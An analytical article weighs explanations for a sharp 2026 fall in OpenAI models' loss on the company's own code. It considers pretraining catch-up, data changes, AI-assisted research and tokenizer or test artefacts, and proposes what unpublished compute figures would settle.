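gw argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problems, applied the research it had accumulated and made use of compute that had become available in the meantime. The break in METR's chart coincides with the model of around March 2026 that Brockman described as two years of research.

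OpenAI could have fitted in another large training run, or several overlapping ones, between GPT-6.2 and this model. gw estimates that five or six months separate the two, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs last three or four months.

The size is also plausible. Two years of compute growth at the historical rate gives a factor of 16, which would be enough on its own if the irreducible loss were below about 0.47. Methods that improve threefold a year give another factor of 9 over the same period. The combined factor of 144 is more than the table shows is needed, even for an irreducible loss of 0.6.

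Magic, a company that builds coding models, provides separate evidence that better methods can save this much. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, it reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3's pretraining used. Magic attributes the improvement to gains that compounded over time. This result doesn't show what OpenAI did, but it does show that leading open-weight models could have been trained with much less compute.

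gw calls the catch-up account the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. That seems a reasonable starting point, because the account needs no new cause and matches the known dates. It remains an inference from public remarks and outside estimates, however, and OpenAI has not published the compute behind any of the points.

### Better data, or just more code

OpenAI may also have improved its training data. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

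That example would affect this test in particular, because a model trained on a larger share of code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it becomes no better at predicting other text. Ord raised this objection to the chart. Ivanov replies that his results were similar for code and web text, so the objection may not matter much. His evidence is indirect, because he studied how the loss of open-weight models relates to their benchmark scores, and OpenAI could have changed its data in a way that the developers of those models did not. Publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would allow a better test.

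### AI-assisted research

METR estimates that, at Anthropic, AI systems doing research probably account for most of the recent speedup. For OpenAI, the dates make this an unlikely explanation for the start of the fall. If the March 2026 model took three or four months to train, its developers had settled most of its design by the end of 2025. AI assistance could have contributed more to later models.

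Pachocki also expects the largest effect to come later. KIberblick reports that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, which doesn't rule out a smaller contribution in 2026.

If AI assistance had driven the fall, the loss should also have fallen faster at other companies with similar tools. Anthropic's loss did fall faster, but the change in trend was less distinct. The difference is easier to explain if OpenAI had a backlog that Anthropic lacked.

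### An artefact of the test

Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.15 fall in loss. All the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss and affects the differences between them less. If the difference between two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the average difference over 10,000 independent tokens would be 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real test would need more than 10,000, but not an enormous number. A small test is more likely to mislead because it covers only a few kinds of program.

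The change of tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 could also distort the curve, unless the published figures correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scores 0.91 would therefore have improved by about 0.05, even though the curve would look flat.

The same change can't explain the fall in 2026, because the change happened two years earlier. A tokenizer would have to split the code into 20% more tokens than before to produce the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.76. There is no evidence of such a change, and the usual practice is to enlarge the vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer tokens. An artefact could therefore have exaggerated the contrast between the two periods, but it probably didn't create the fall.

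### Why the capability indices did not bend

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sharp fall in loss should speed up the rise in benchmark scores. METR looked for this speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index (MCI) and found it in neither.

OpenAI's models show the same thing. Their ECI rose by 16 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The rate between December 2024 and April 2026 was 14 points a year.

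On December 5, 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens. Getting better at using output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The researchers think the balance between the two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the scores reflect both skills.

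Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's models gained 14 points on the index in 2025, 1 from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens, and that each source contributed 7 points in 2026. The contribution from lower loss would have grown sevenfold, but the index would still have risen by 14 points.

The explanation works only if progress in using tokens slowed around the time pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute back to pretraining, or if the early gains from reinforcement learning had begun to run out. Otherwise the timing would be a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

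Researchers could test it by scoring the same models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. Better use of long reasoning would then matter much less, and the 2026 break should appear in the scores. If it did not, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code would seem to have had little effect on the skills the benchmarks cover.

The indices may also be missing recent changes in capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Most benchmarks use problems with known answers, so they would not directly measure a new ability to solve open mathematical problems. Results for the 2026 models also span less than a year, and a modest change in slope could take longer than that to stand out from the noise.

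### What the missing figures would settle

OpenAI has published a loss for each model but not its training compute, text or tokenizer. The explanations predict different things about those figures.

| Explanation | What the figures would show |
|---|---|
| More compute | Training compute rose sharply in 2026, and the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute |
| Accumulated research | The new models lie well below the old curve, with much of the drop in one step around March 2026 |
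| Better or more relevant data | Older methods trained on the new data recover much of the gain, which may be smaller on other kinds of text |
| AI-assisted research | The models move further below the old curve with each release, at a growing rate |
| Test artefact | The fall shrinks when OpenAI measures loss per byte or uses a larger and more varied test |

Several of these could be true together. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to illustrate how a company could separate the effect of methods from that of compute. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 3.3.

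Part of that gain may depend on the larger budget. To find out, the company also trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. The difference between 2.5 and 3.3 comes from methods that work better at larger scale.

To separate the effect of data from that of other methods, the company would also have to train models with the old recipe on the new text and with the new recipe on the old text, as Patel and Han did with small public models. To learn whether people or AI systems had found the improvements, it would still need to compare research teams that work with and without AI assistance.
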